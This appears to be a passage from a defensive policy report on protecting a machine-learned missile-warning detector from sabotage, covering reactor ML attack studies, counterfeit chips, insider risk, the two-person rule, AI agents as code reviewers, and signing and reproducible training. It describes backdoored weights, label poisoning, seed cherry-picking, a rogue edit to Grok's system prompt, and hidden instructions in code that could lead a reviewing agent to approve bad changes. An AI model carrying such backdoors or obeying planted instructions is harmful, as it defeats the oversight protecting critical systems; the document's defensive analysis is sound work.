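Engineers can also point a sensor at stars of known brightness, which should reveal a steady bias. A fault that appeared only at certain brightness levels, or only after a certain date, could pass that test. Engineers can also compare readings from two satellites that watch the same launch, but this check is much weaker if both satellites contain the same faulty part.

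### The nearest public studies come from nuclear power

There is little public research on sabotaging machine-learned warning detectors. The closest work is on nuclear reactors, whose designers want to use machine learning to help run plants with few or no operators on site.

*Cyber Attack and Defense Use Cases for Autonomous and Remote Operations* (Spirito, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), an Idaho National Laboratory report, lists everything an adversary might attack in an imaginary reactor control system. The list includes TensorFlow, Python, Keras, the experts who wrote the algorithms, the database of sensor readings, and the quarterly updates that a fictional supplier sends to the plant. A warning detector updated every quarter would have nearly the same targets.

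A year later, researchers from Idaho National Laboratory and two universities built some of these attacks. In *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics*, Spirito, Gomez and colleagues (2022) report that both university teams subverted a machine-learning system, including by making it misclassify changes in a reactor's condition. This is evidence that the attacks work on plant data in a laboratory, but the teams worked largely with simulated plants and did not test the attacks against a defended, operating plant.

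The report also contains a fictional supply-chain case. An underpaid engineer at a power company hides sabotage in the software of an industrial controller and distributes it as a security patch. The controller passes its design and validation tests, then destroys a steam generator. Investigators see nothing wrong in the code and find the fault only when they run the controller in a simulation for long enough. Spirito remarks that the story grossly simplifies how to hunt for such an insider, but its technical point is sound, because a test cannot reveal a fault that appears only after the test would have ended.

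Spirito and colleagues advise reactor designers to vet the open-source machine-learning libraries they use and to connect this work to their search for malicious insiders. They also suggest watching for a skew in a model's errors as a sign of a hidden trigger. That check looks weak against backdoors that stay inactive in ordinary use. In Ariffin and colleagues' tests, the backdoor hardly changed overall accuracy, although scores for rare classes fell.

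Reactors are easier to protect than warning systems. Known physics links a plant's temperature, pressure and flow, so software can check each instrument against the others. Engineers can simulate most faults, and the plant constantly produces data on normal running. An operator who doubts the readings can usually shut the reactor down, which costs money but is normally safe. Missile warning has no such safe option, because ignoring a doubtful report and acting on it can both be disastrous. A foreign state also produces much of what a warning satellite observes, whereas a saboteur has to break into a plant or one of its suppliers to influence the plant's readings.

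A workshop of 23 specialists in January 2025 reached a similar view of what machine learning adds to older supply-chain risks. *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain* (Case Lackner and Zarka, 2025) singles out the importance of training data and the difficulty of understanding a model's calculations. Both concerns apply at least as strongly to a warning detector as to a power plant.

### Counterfeit parts in military equipment

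In 2012 the Senate Armed Services Committee published an inquiry into counterfeit electronics in American weapons. It found about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits from 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million parts. Where investigators could trace the parts, over 70 per cent had come from China. Some of the suspected counterfeits had reached the mission computers of THAAD, a missile defence system, and replacing them cost nearly $2.7 million. Also in 2012, GAO posed as a buyer on internet trading sites and obtained 16 supposedly military-grade parts, none of which was genuine.

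The trade in counterfeit electronics has continued. In May 2024 an American court sentenced Onur Aksoy, a Florida dealer, to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco network equipment. According to the Justice Department, some of it ended up in sensitive military systems, including ones that supported fighter jets and the B-52 bomber.

These counterfeiters sold used or inferior parts as new to make money, and the usual result is equipment that fails early. The cases show that parts of unknown origin have passed through military purchasing many times. A saboteur could use the same route, and would take more care than a dealer who sands off an old label and prints a new one. The cases don't show that any state has planted a sabotaged chip in a weapon or a satellite.

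### What part testing can and cannot find

NSA's guidance on chips, *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), begins with the harm that a failure would do. The highest of its three levels of assurance is for systems whose failure or subversion could threaten the existence of the United States, spread across many military systems and interrupt essential capabilities. Missile warning as a whole seems to belong at that level.

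Under the guidance, no networked component should have a lower level than another component with which it shares a trusted relationship or an unfiltered connection. An infrared sensor that feeds the warning computers directly would therefore need the same protection as they do, even if a programme office argued for one level lower because the radars provide a backup and the middle level allows for systems with redundant capabilities.

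NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), the detailed advice for the highest level, covers field programmable gate arrays, which are chips whose circuits the buyer configures by loading a file. It assumes a national effort by the adversary and at least one compromised insider with a security clearance, so secure buildings and cleared staff cannot be the only protection. The guide addresses ten threats, including counterfeit chips, a swapped configuration file and altered design software. Altered design software is another case of Thompson's problem, because the tool can corrupt an engineer's sound circuit design while translating it. NSA tells programmes to block automatic updates of these tools and to check their output.

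Inspectors test the chips themselves in order from the least to the most destructive method. They look at the package, X-ray it, open it and run electrical tests. These steps should expose a chip from an unauthorised factory or an extra component hidden in the package. To find a change made inside the authorised factory, a laboratory has to strip the chip layer by layer, photograph each layer and compare the images with the original design or a trusted example.

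Puschner, Moos and colleagues measured how well such a comparison works in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). They imaged four chips of different generations and compared the images with design files in which colleagues had made 40 small changes. They found 37 of the changes. The three they missed were all on the newest chip, which had the smallest features. The result is encouraging for older technology, but a laboratory may not have the manufacturer's design files.

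Stripping a chip also destroys it, so a laboratory can examine only a few. NSA says the full comparison may be limited to a single device. One device is enough to find a change to the factory's masks, the templates used to print every chip in a batch, but it gives little protection if an adversary swaps individual chips. If 10 chips in a lot of 1,000 are altered, stripping one at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding the sabotage, and stripping 50 has about a 40 per cent chance. A satellite may need only a few copies of a particular chip, and the adversary wants the altered ones to be among those installed.

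The NSA tries to close this gap by giving each genuine chip a cryptographic identity after inspection, so engineers can later confirm that nobody has swapped it. It also warns that a corrupt laboratory could discard the samples and send back photographs of a good chip. A programme can test the laboratory by hiding known bad parts among the samples, or use two laboratories.

Comparing a part with a trusted example cannot reveal a malicious function that was in the original design, because the trusted example contains it too. NSA refers programmes to its specialists for this threat. Ordinary electrical testing has the same limitation as testing a model's weights, because a circuit triggered by a rare combination of signals behaves correctly until that combination appears.

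Guidance for custom chips is less advanced. Such chips matter for warning satellites because the circuit that reads out an infrared array is normally custom-made. According to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*, the NSA published a catalogue of threats in 18 categories on 25 August 2026, along with the first of three guides, which covers the lowest level of assurance. The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* page does not yet list guides for the two higher levels.

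### Nuclear Enterprise Assurance

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds and maintains American nuclear warheads, has a programme called Nuclear Enterprise Assurance to guard against sabotage. The programme aims to prevent, detect or mitigate threats to the weapons and to the capabilities that support them (NNSA, 2026). It covers a weapon from design to retirement and now includes a ten-year strategy for cyber risks.

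Concern about parts predates the strategy. GAO's *Nuclear Supply Chain* (2018) reported a trend towards foreign suppliers for the non-nuclear components of weapons, and NNSA had recognised that a counterfeit or sabotaged component could make a weapon malfunction. GAO's *Nuclear Supply Chain* (2019) repeated the warning. *50 U.S.C. § 2786* defines supply chain risk broadly, including an adversary's attempt to "maliciously introduce unwanted function" during design, manufacture, distribution, installation or maintenance. A backdoor in a model's weights would fit that wording, but the programme exists to protect warheads, and the Space Force runs the warning satellites.

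NNSA's experience suggests how hard it would be to do the same for a learned detector. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023) found that the agency was still at an early stage of listing the digital systems it had to protect. NNSA estimated that its sites might have hundreds of thousands of digital systems for production and building control. It had no estimate for those in or connected to the weapons, because it had not yet formally defined them. In exercises with a fictional weapon, the agency found that it lacked a realistic model of the cyber threats to its weapons. Officials said they were developing one.

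NNSA had two advantages that builders of a warning detector would lack. Many American warheads date from the 1970s and 1980s and contain few digital parts, and their designs change slowly. A learned detector is entirely digital, and its weights change every quarter, perhaps along with its libraries and compiler.

Subcontractors' cybersecurity was a weak point even for nuclear warheads. In 2022 GAO found that NNSA and its contractors did not oversee it consistently. NNSA's rules required the contractors to do so, but FedScoop reported that three of the seven told GAO they did not believe their contracts required it.

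## Insiders and the two-person rule

Some contractor employees, military personnel and civil servants change learned detectors as part of their job, so they can alter one without breaking into any system.

### Who can change the detector

| Role | What they could alter | Trace it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller | Labels on the records they handle | A logged edit under their name, which may look like an honest mistake |
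| Data curator | Which records go into training, testing and any replay buffer | A changed list of records, if someone has kept the old list |
| Training engineer | Code, settings, starting weights, and which trained version goes forward | Code history and run logs, but nothing readable in the weights |
| Administrator | Any file on the machines they run, including the logs | Log entries copied to a computer that someone else runs |
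| Release approver | Pass marks and exceptions to the tests | A signed decision that looks like a matter of judgement |
| Loader | The installed version, the threshold and other settings | A mismatch between the installed files and the approved ones |

A training engineer could weaken a detector without falsifying anything. Training usually involves random numbers, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different detectors. Suppose one run in 20 produces a detector that misses half the launches of a new missile. An engineer who trains 45 versions has about a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one such detector and could submit it. The data, code and log for that run would all be genuine. The only clue would be the 44 discarded runs, so operators should fix the number of runs in advance and keep every result.

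Administrators have the widest access to a learned detector, though they may never enter the room where it runs. A 1996 Department of Defense weapon-safety manual defined access to a nuclear weapon as physical or electrical closeness that gives someone an opportunity to tamper with it. An administrator's account can give its user the same opportunity to tamper with a detector, even from another city.

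### Malice, coercion and shortcuts

A log can show who changed a file but not why. The same edit might come from an employee who has a grudge, is being blackmailed by a foreign intelligence service, or is trying to meet a deadline.

Well-meant shortcuts are probably the most common insider problem. A tired labeller might accept whatever the current detector suggests. An engineer who has data on only 40 launches of a new missile, 8 of them reserved for testing the detector, might move those 8 into the training set. This may improve the detector, but nobody can then measure how well it recognises that missile. NORAD took a similar risk in 1979 when it tested software on its live warning computers because it had no separate test system.

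People who take shortcuts seldom hide them, so managers can usually find out by asking, as long as an honest answer doesn't end a career. They can then remove the cause, perhaps by allowing more time or buying another computer. If they don't, the shortcuts can hide sabotage, because when half the staff skip a review before a deadline, nobody notices one more skipped review.

Coercion is harder to spot because the person may have an excellent record and no wish to do harm. Someone being coerced needs a way to report the threat without automatically losing their job. A patient saboteur may also build a good record on purpose, as the XZ Utils attacker did for about two years.

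### ByteDance and xAI

Two AI companies have publicly blamed insiders for interfering with their systems. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sued a former doctoral intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). ByteDance alleges that he tampered with the code of a model-training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. It dismissed him that August. In a statement that Futurism quoted, ByteDance said he had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of one research project, but that this did not affect its commercial products or large models.

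These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and a company has reason to play down the damage. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the former intern did not immediately respond to emails. He was evidently a capable researcher. Days after news of the lawsuit, Yicai Global's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award* reported that a leading machine-learning conference had honoured a paper on which he was first author. Managers tend to give capable researchers more access and less supervision, but technical ability does not show whether someone would misuse either.

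In the xAI case, someone changed the system prompt of the company's chatbot, Grok. A system prompt is a set of instructions for how a model should behave, which users do not normally see. The change was made in the early hours of 14 May 2025 to the prompt for Grok's replies on the social network X, and Grok began making claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident," xAI said in a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that the company had reversed the change and promised further checks on employees' access to the prompt.

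xAI did not disclose who had made the change or how, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, as The Decoder (2025) noted. Whatever the company did after February, an employee could still bypass review three months later. A review process gives little protection if one person can change the live system without going through it.

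A detector's closest equivalent to a system prompt is its settings file. One person can change the behaviour of either system with a small edit, without touching the weights. However, Grok's users noticed the strange answers almost immediately, and xAI began publishing its prompts so that outsiders could check later changes. A warning detector has no public users, and its operators could hardly publish its threshold. If the detection rate for one type of missile were lowered, they might see no sign of it until someone launched one.

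A military programme that caught an insider changing a detector would probably classify the incident, so public cases are a poor guide to how often this happens.

### What the two-person rule requires

The Air Force calls its version of the rule the two-person concept. *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (Department of the Air Force, 2020) requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, a nuclear weapon system or a critical component, meaning a specially designated part or piece of software. Both must have a reliability certification, know the task and its safety and security requirements, and be "capable of promptly detecting an incorrect act or improper procedure". Someone who didn't know the task could watch a missile technician's every movement and still not know whether the technician had connected the right cable.

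Staff must report a violation if a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper, even if nothing seems wrong. An improperly stored critical component loses its certification unless investigators can positively rule out tampering. The same standard would be very demanding for a learned detector. Suppose an engineer spent an evening alone with newly trained weights before anyone had recorded the file's fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents. Nobody could rule out an edit by looking at the weights, so the programme would have to discard them and train again.

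Even under the two-person rule, the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) allow one of the two officers in a launch control centre to sleep on duty. Both must stay awake when the risk is higher, for example when the codes for checking orders are unlocked or, with a narrow exception for certain commanders, when a visitor is present. Managers of a warning detector could similarly require a second person only when someone working alone could do lasting damage.

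They would probably have to adopt the two-person rule by choice. The surety instruction applies to the Space Force, but its two-person requirement is written for weapons, weapon systems and their critical components. The missile safety rules exclude the Space Force.

### The rule at each step of an update

The two-person rule works well for copying, signing and loading the model artifact. Before one administrator installs the artifact, a second can compare its fingerprint with the approved one and check that the settings belong to the right satellite. Either of them can recognise a mistake. For one type of door in its missile launch centres, the Air Force also requires the maintenance team to confirm each seal's serial number with an office elsewhere. A loading team could confirm the artifact's fingerprint in the same way, so that two dishonest loaders would also need an accomplice in the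 other office.

Two people can also check the rule that selects records from the archive, since it is ordinary code. Labels are harder to check because there are so many. At ten seconds a record, one person would need about 2,800 hours to label a million records. The programme would need about 11 full-time staff to have two people label every record independently within a quarter. In practice the second labeller would check only the records labelled as launches and the doubtful cases, so the programme would still need the independent list of confirmed launches to find any launches that an insider had marked as non-launches.

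Training code falls somewhere in between. A competent reviewer can follow a short change, but may miss a harmful line in a long one or approve the change out of trust in its author. The xAI case also shows that somebody may bypass the review. The training computers should therefore run only code that a second person has approved.

The two-person rule requires two people to be present and each to be able to detect an incorrect act. It fails for a detector's weights because two engineers can look at the same file without either being able to see whether the other has added a backdoor.

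Like trained weights, the contents of a missile's guidance computer cannot be read by eye, but the Air Force can check them. The computer calculates a number from its memory, and staff compare it with the number calculated by a separate system. This works because the correct contents are known in advance. Newly trained weights have no known correct version to compare with, unless a second team can repeat the training exactly. A matching number confirms that the loaders have the file the engineers produced, but that file may itself be bad.

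### The Personnel Reliability Program

The two-person rule gives no protection if both people are working for the adversary, so the Department of Defense also screens them. Its *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) covers people with specified duties involving nuclear weapons, the materials that control their use, nuclear command-and-control systems, and nuclear material. An official interviews each candidate and reviews the person's security investigation, personnel file and medical assessment. Drug testing is mandatory for military and civilian staff. Investigators repeat the investigation every five years, and some command-and-control staff face random polygraph tests.

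Screening continues between investigations. Officials observe certified staff at work and may review their police, credit and medical records. Staff must report anything about themselves or a certified colleague that could affect reliability. These checks give the programme some chance of noticing debt and other pressures that make a person easier to coerce, or a grudge like the one ByteDance alleges.

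For many jobs, the manual ranks posts by access and technical knowledge. A maintenance worker with both holds a "critical" post, which normally requires eligibility for Top Secret information. One with access but no technical knowledge holds a "controlled" post, which requires eligibility only for Secret information. Support staff without access fall outside the programme.

By this logic, a training engineer would hold a critical post and a labeller a controlled one. That would understate the risk from the labeller, who could change 20 labels without understanding neural networks. The programme would cover either job only if officials treated the detector as part of a nuclear command-and-control system and designated the jobs accordingly. They could reasonably do so, because the Pentagon already counts warning as part of nuclear command, control and communications.

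Contractors can fall under the programme too. A 2016 Department of Defense instruction reserves these posts for military and civilian employees unless the head of the military department or agency decides that contractors are needed. According to President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42*, contractors in designated posts must be American citizens with a security clearance, and their contracts must include the requirements. The dispute over what warhead contractors had to oversee suggests that the wording of these contracts matters. The volunteers who maintain open-source libraries would remain outside the programme whatever the contracts said.

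It is hard to measure whether the screening stops sabotage. The military departments report annually to the Pentagon, which analyses trends in how many people lose their certification. Those figures can show that officials are removing people, but someone who loses certification because of alcohol would not necessarily have committed sabotage.

Years without an incident are weak evidence that screening works. Suppose 100 people work on a detector and one person in 10,000 would sabotage it. Without screening, there is about a 99 per cent chance that the team contains no saboteur. If screening removed half of all saboteurs, the chance would rise to 99.5 per cent. A clean record would therefore be almost equally likely with or without screening.

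### Giving the second person something to check

A second person can judge whether a particular recording shows a launch but cannot judge a table of weights. Useful controls therefore check the weights indirectly, by having the second person review records. The simplest is to have an independent second team relabel the records, as described earlier.

A separately trained comparison model extends the two-person rule to the finished detector. A second team trains its own model with its own labels, code and random starting weights. Both models then classify the same new records, and people examine those on which the models disagree. If each model wrongly reports 0.1 per cent of a million non-launches a quarter and the errors are independent, the models will disagree on about 2,000 of these records, or roughly 22 a day, which a small team could examine in full.

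The comparison should expose an engineer who submitted an unusually bad version, as long as the records include enough launches of the type of missile that version misses. It would not reveal a backdoor before release unless the trigger appeared in the records. Keeping both models in service could expose the backdoor during an attack, but operators would have only minutes to decide which model was right. Deceptive missile tests staged by a foreign state would cause errors in both models.

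The third control is to divide authority, so that no one person can alter the data, train the detector and approve its release. Software can enforce this with threshold signatures, which are valid only if enough of the authorised people sign. The missile safety rules not only pair people up but also forbid any individual, courier team or installation team to hold a combination of codes and devices that would reveal how to launch a weapon, so even a dishonest pair would lack part of what it needed.

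Another of these rules would transfer well to retraining. A person who has seen the expected memory-check number for a missile site may not enter that site until the missile's computer has calculated the number and staff have verified it. Presumably someone who knew the number in advance could alter the memory in a way that still produced it. Similarly, anyone who has seen the secret test records should stay out of training until the test is over, because they could train a detector to get exactly those records right.

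Dividing control of a detector among separate groups can greatly reduce the risk of sabotage by insiders. Suppose 30 people work on a detector and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being disloyal. If each has full control, there is about a 3 per cent chance that at least one disloyal person can sabotage it alone. If one group of ten controls the data, another the training and a third the release, and sabotage requires a disloyal person in each group, the chance falls to about one in a million.

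That figure assumes that the groups are independent and that each can detect what the others do wrong. The groups are not independent if a single administrator manages all their accounts. If the training and release groups cannot detect poisoned labels, one disloyal person in the data group is enough to compromise the detector, and the risk is about 1 per cent. The verifiers should also belong to a different organisation from the builders, as the Air Force already requires for its independent surety analyses.

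Dividing authority also means that more people work with the detector, whereas the missile safety rules keep the number involved in any operation to a minimum. A second labelling team gives an adversary more people to approach, but it is probably worth having if its members can only read the archive and record objections.

### AI agents as reviewers

Software teams increasingly use AI agents, programs built on language models that can write, run and review code. An agent could not count as the second person under the Air Force definition, which requires people with reliability certifications. It might still be able to do the second person's job, since it might find a faulty line of code that a tired colleague would miss.

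The agent's ability to catch faults is easier to measure than a person's loyalty. Operators could plant 300 known faults in proposed code changes and count how many the agent catches. If it caught all of them, they could be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than about 1 per cent of faults of that kind. But an adversary would look for a different kind of fault, and could try many versions of an attack on a copy of the agent before submitting one.

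Two agents may also overlook the same faults. If a human reviewer and an agent each miss 20 per cent of bad changes independently, only 4 per cent will get past both. If one copy of a model reviews code written by another copy, up to 20 per cent could still get through. Similarly, the Air Force does not allow two staff members with only interim certifications to form a two-person team.

A reviewing agent also follows instructions that somebody controls. An administrator who could edit the agent's prompt, as an employee apparently did with Grok's, could submit a bad change and get the agent to approve it, so one person would control both approvals. An outsider might do something similar by hiding instructions in a code comment or data file that the agent reads.

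The Air Force's rules for visitors are a better model for agents than its rules for team members. An unqualified person may enter a restricted area for a specific task only if a two-person team escorts them, and the escorts must be able to recognise an incorrect act. Under an equivalent rule, two qualified people would have to approve anything an agent wrote. A reviewing agent could block a change or ask for a closer look, but its approval would not replace either of theirs. A false objection would cause a delay, but a quarterly schedule usually leaves time for one.

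The two-person rule could be undermined if agents propose code changes faster than staff can review them. If agents proposed 200 changes a week and two people each spent 15 minutes on every one, the reviews would take 100 hours of staff time a week. Staff under that pressure would start to skim, so managers would have to limit the number of changes to what two people can read in full.

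## Signatures, provenance records and repeatable training

The fingerprint that two administrators compare before loading a detector is a cryptographic hash. Most software supply-chain security controls use hashes to show that a file has not changed since somebody approved it. Repeating the training can also show that the approved weights came from the recorded data and code.

### Hashes and signatures

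A hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a hash of 256 binary digits, or 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit changes about half of the hash's digits. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one, and guessing would take around 10⁷⁷ attempts. Anyone who has the correct hash from a trusted source can therefore detect any change to the file.

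One hash can also cover a large set of records. To build a Merkle tree, a program hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. The 1,002,000 records in the quarterly update need 20 rounds of pairing. To prove that a launch is in the set, the archive only has to supply its record and 20 other hashes, which total 640 bytes. An inspector could check all 40 launches of the new missile this way without receiving the other million records.

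A hash alone does not show who calculated it, so an intruder who replaces a file can replace the hash stored beside it too. Digital signatures solve this with two linked keys: a private key that the signer keeps secret, and a public key that anyone may have. In a toy version of the RSA method, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign a hash with the value 4, the signer calculates

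4⁷ mod 33 = 16

where "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33. Anyone can check the signature, 16, with the public key:

16³ mod 33 = 4

If a public key used the number 33, a forger could work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers with more than 600 digits, which nobody can factor today. A large quantum computer could factor them. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from agencies in four countries, therefore recommends quantum-resistant signatures, which rely on different mathematics.

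A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed this exact file. It does not prove that the signer examined the file, that the file is safe, or that the signer was authorized to use the key.

### What each control proves

Signing a learned detector means signing several files together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. A program lists the hash of every file in the package, such as the weights, the settings and any data sets, and the signer signs the list. If someone pairs the right weights with another satellite's threshold, the signature check fails, even if both files are genuine.

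Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the signing tool, which can check that the signer is the person or organisation the user expects. The standard also works with an organisation's own keys, so a closed network could use it. But the signature does not show how the weights were produced. In June 2025, OpenSSF was still working with the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) to add details such as training data sources. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also aims for tamper-proof records about models.

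A provenance record fills part of this gap. In-toto, a format for signed statements, combines a file's hash with a claim about the file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for protecting software builds, defines a provenance claim that lists the inputs, the build instructions and the system that ran them. SLSA recommends this format but does not require it. Neither format was designed specifically for models, but engineers can record a training run as a build and include the data set's hash among the inputs.

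The provenance record proves that a particular build system reported making this file from these inputs. If an intruder controls the build system, as in the SolarWinds case, the report may be false. SLSA (2025) released the current version of its specification, 1.2, in November 2025. This version added a Source Track, which covers how people write, review and manage source code. A warning programme could apply the same rules to its label file, so that nobody could change a label without a second person's review.

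A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the libraries in a program and their versions, and an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models and data sets. The two main formats are CycloneDX, which has been able to describe models and data sets since version 1.5 (2023), and SPDX, which has done so since version 3.0 (2024). Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, points out that both formats document a model's history without cryptographic verification. An operator can sign the list, but the signature proves only who issued it, not that the list is complete. The lists are most useful after someone discovers a compromised component. When the XZ Utils backdoor became known, an operator with complete lists could have found every affected machine in minutes.

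The Update Framework (TUF) controls which version of a file, including a model, a computer will accept. The people responsible for releases hold separate keys, and the computer accepts an update only if enough of them, for example three out of five, have signed it. If a thief has a 1 per cent chance of stealing any one key in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least three of the five is about one in 100,000. The thefts would not be independent if all five keys were on the same server.

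TUF also numbers each release, and a computer that has installed version 12 will reject version 11. An adversary with a new missile may want the operators of a warning detector to run an old version trained before the missile existed. The old package is genuine and its signatures are valid, so the computer can detect the rollback only from the version number. Expiry dates stop an attacker from hiding newer releases indefinitely, but staff on an isolated network would have to import newly signed expiry dates regularly.

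### One update through a signed chain

With these controls in place, the quarterly update produces a series of signed records, each containing the hash of the previous one.

| Step | Contents of the signed record | Signer |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Hash of each recording, with its time, sensor and calibration version | Ground station |
| Label | Hash of the recording, its label and any later revision | Labeller |
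| Select | Top hash of the tree covering all 1,002,000 records | Data curator |
| Train | Hashes of the data set, code, libraries, starting weights and finished weights, plus the random seed | Training computer |
| Package | Hashes of the converted weights, network structure and settings | Packaging computer |
| Test | Hash of the package and results for each missile type | Test team |
| Release | Hash of the package, version number and expiry date | Three of five approvers |

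Testing comes after packaging here because packaging converts the weights file, which changes its hash. Signed results from tests run before packaging would refer to a file that never enters service.

Administrators install the signers' public keys on the operational computer at the start, by a separate route. Before loading the package, the computer checks that three approvers have signed the release and that the version number is higher than the last one. It then follows the hashes back through the test, packaging and training records to the data set. Finally, it hashes the files it received and compares the hashes with the list.

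If someone swaps the weights file on the disk that carries it between networks, the new file will have a different hash and the computer will not load it. To succeed, the intruder would also have to alter the checking program or its stored keys, or replace the weights after the check. Regular checks of the weights in memory should reveal a later replacement.

Theft of the training computer's signing key is more dangerous than theft of the packaging key. A thief with the packaging key could sign any weights, and a computer that checked only that signature would load them. If the computer checked the full chain, the thief would also need a matching training record and the approvers' signatures. A thief who had the training computer's key and had also replaced the trained weights with a backdoored file could sign a record claiming that the approved data and code had produced that file. The backdoored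 detector would probably pass its tests, and honest staff would then sign the rest of the chain. Somebody would have to repeat the training to expose the false record.

Poisoned data gets through the whole chain if someone signs it in good faith. If an adversary changes 20 of the 40 labels before anyone signs them, every later hash matches and every signature is valid. Hashes and signatures check data against its source and do not cover changes made before publication (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). The hashes would immediately expose any label changes made after signing, so each recording and label needs a signature as early as possible. However, even a signature made inside the satellite would not reveal that a foreign state had staged the launch.

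The records still help after someone discovers the poisoned labels. They identify the account that changed the labels and every version of the detector trained on them, so the operators know which versions to withdraw.

### Why repeated training gives different weights

With ordinary software, a second party can compile the same source code and compare the result with the supplier's program bit for bit. The Air Force requires this kind of check for nuclear critical software. If the files match, nobody has altered the program since compilation, unless the same sabotage affected both builds.

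Retraining a detector on the same records usually gives slightly different weights, and one reason is that rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Training adds up long lists of numbers millions of times, so small differences spread through all the weights.

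In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) attribute the differences between types of graphics processor (GPU) to this rounding and to two factors that change the order of the sums. Different GPUs divide each calculation differently among thousands of parallel threads, and the time a thread waits for data also varies. Fixing the order is not enough for chips from different makers, because they also round intermediate results differently, as Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *CertiSum*. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), chip makers disclose only part of how their matrix units round these results.

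Random numbers and software versions cause further variation. Training typically uses random numbers to set the starting weights and the order of the records. A seed is a number that fixes the random sequence, but *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU all produce different sequences from the same seed. A new library version may also add numbers in a different order. PyTorch has a deterministic mode that makes results repeatable, but *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers only one release on one platform.

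Variation between training runs can be serious for rare classes. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, trained a heart-rhythm classifier 20 times from different random starting weights. The average AUC over all rhythms varied by only 4.1 percentage points, but the AUC for one rhythm with 14 test cases ranged from 0.766 to 0.969, a spread of 20.3 points. A detector's score on a new missile with 8 test records could vary just as widely.

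Accepting a second set of weights because it is close to the first could let a backdoor through. A backdoor may need only small changes to the weights, and an attacker could keep them within the permitted difference. Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies that forged or defeated proof of learning, an earlier scheme that compared weights in this way.

### Methods for repeating a training run

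Srivastava and colleagues found a way for a trainer and an auditor with different GPUs to get identical weights. Both calculate with extra digits and round after each layer of the network, which removes most of the small differences. Differences can remain when a value is near a rounding boundary. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, one GPU might calculate 2.4999 and round down to 2, while the other calculates 2.5001 and rounds up to 3. The trainer therefore logs its rounding choices near the boundaries, and the auditor makes the same choices.

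Both parties also hash the weights at regular intervals during training and store the hashes in a Merkle tree. If the top hashes differ, they compare hashes lower in the tree to find the first interval where their weights diverged. With 1,024 intervals, this takes ten comparisons. Someone can then repeat the training for just that interval to find out which party is wrong.

The method gave exact matches across three NVIDIA GPU types for an image network with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The main drawback is the size of the log, which for the image network was at least 91 megabytes per training step, or about 7 terabytes over the whole run, although the auditor needed only about 25 corrections per step. A dishonest trainer could also falsify some rounding choices,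 but this would allow only small variations on an honest run, and the researchers argue that the trainer could not use it to plant a backdoor of their choice.

Mathematical proofs of correct training would remove the need for a trusted auditor, but they are far slower. Srivastava and colleagues cite one that took 22 minutes for a single training step on a network of 10 million weights. Their own method took 6 seconds for a comparable step.

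Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed checks for whether a set of weights came from the claimed data. Networks temporarily fit recent training records unusually well, and one check looks for this effect in saved versions of the weights. In experiments, the checks caught every attack then known from research on proof of learning. However, Donaghy and colleagues warn that such checks give only probable answers and could miss a backdoor planted with a few records. That would be a serious weakness in a data set where 20 false labels are enough to plant one.

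Choi and colleagues also had the trainer commit to a random seed before training. In a warning programme, this would stop an engineer from trying 45 seeds and submitting the worst result, provided the rules allowed only one seed per update. It would also make it harder to hide a backdoor in the starting weights, as in the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues. The trainer should not choose the seed alone. Two organisations could each pick a number, exchange hashes of their numbers, then reveal the numbers and add them to get the seed. Neither could change its number after seeing the other's, because the hash would no longer match.

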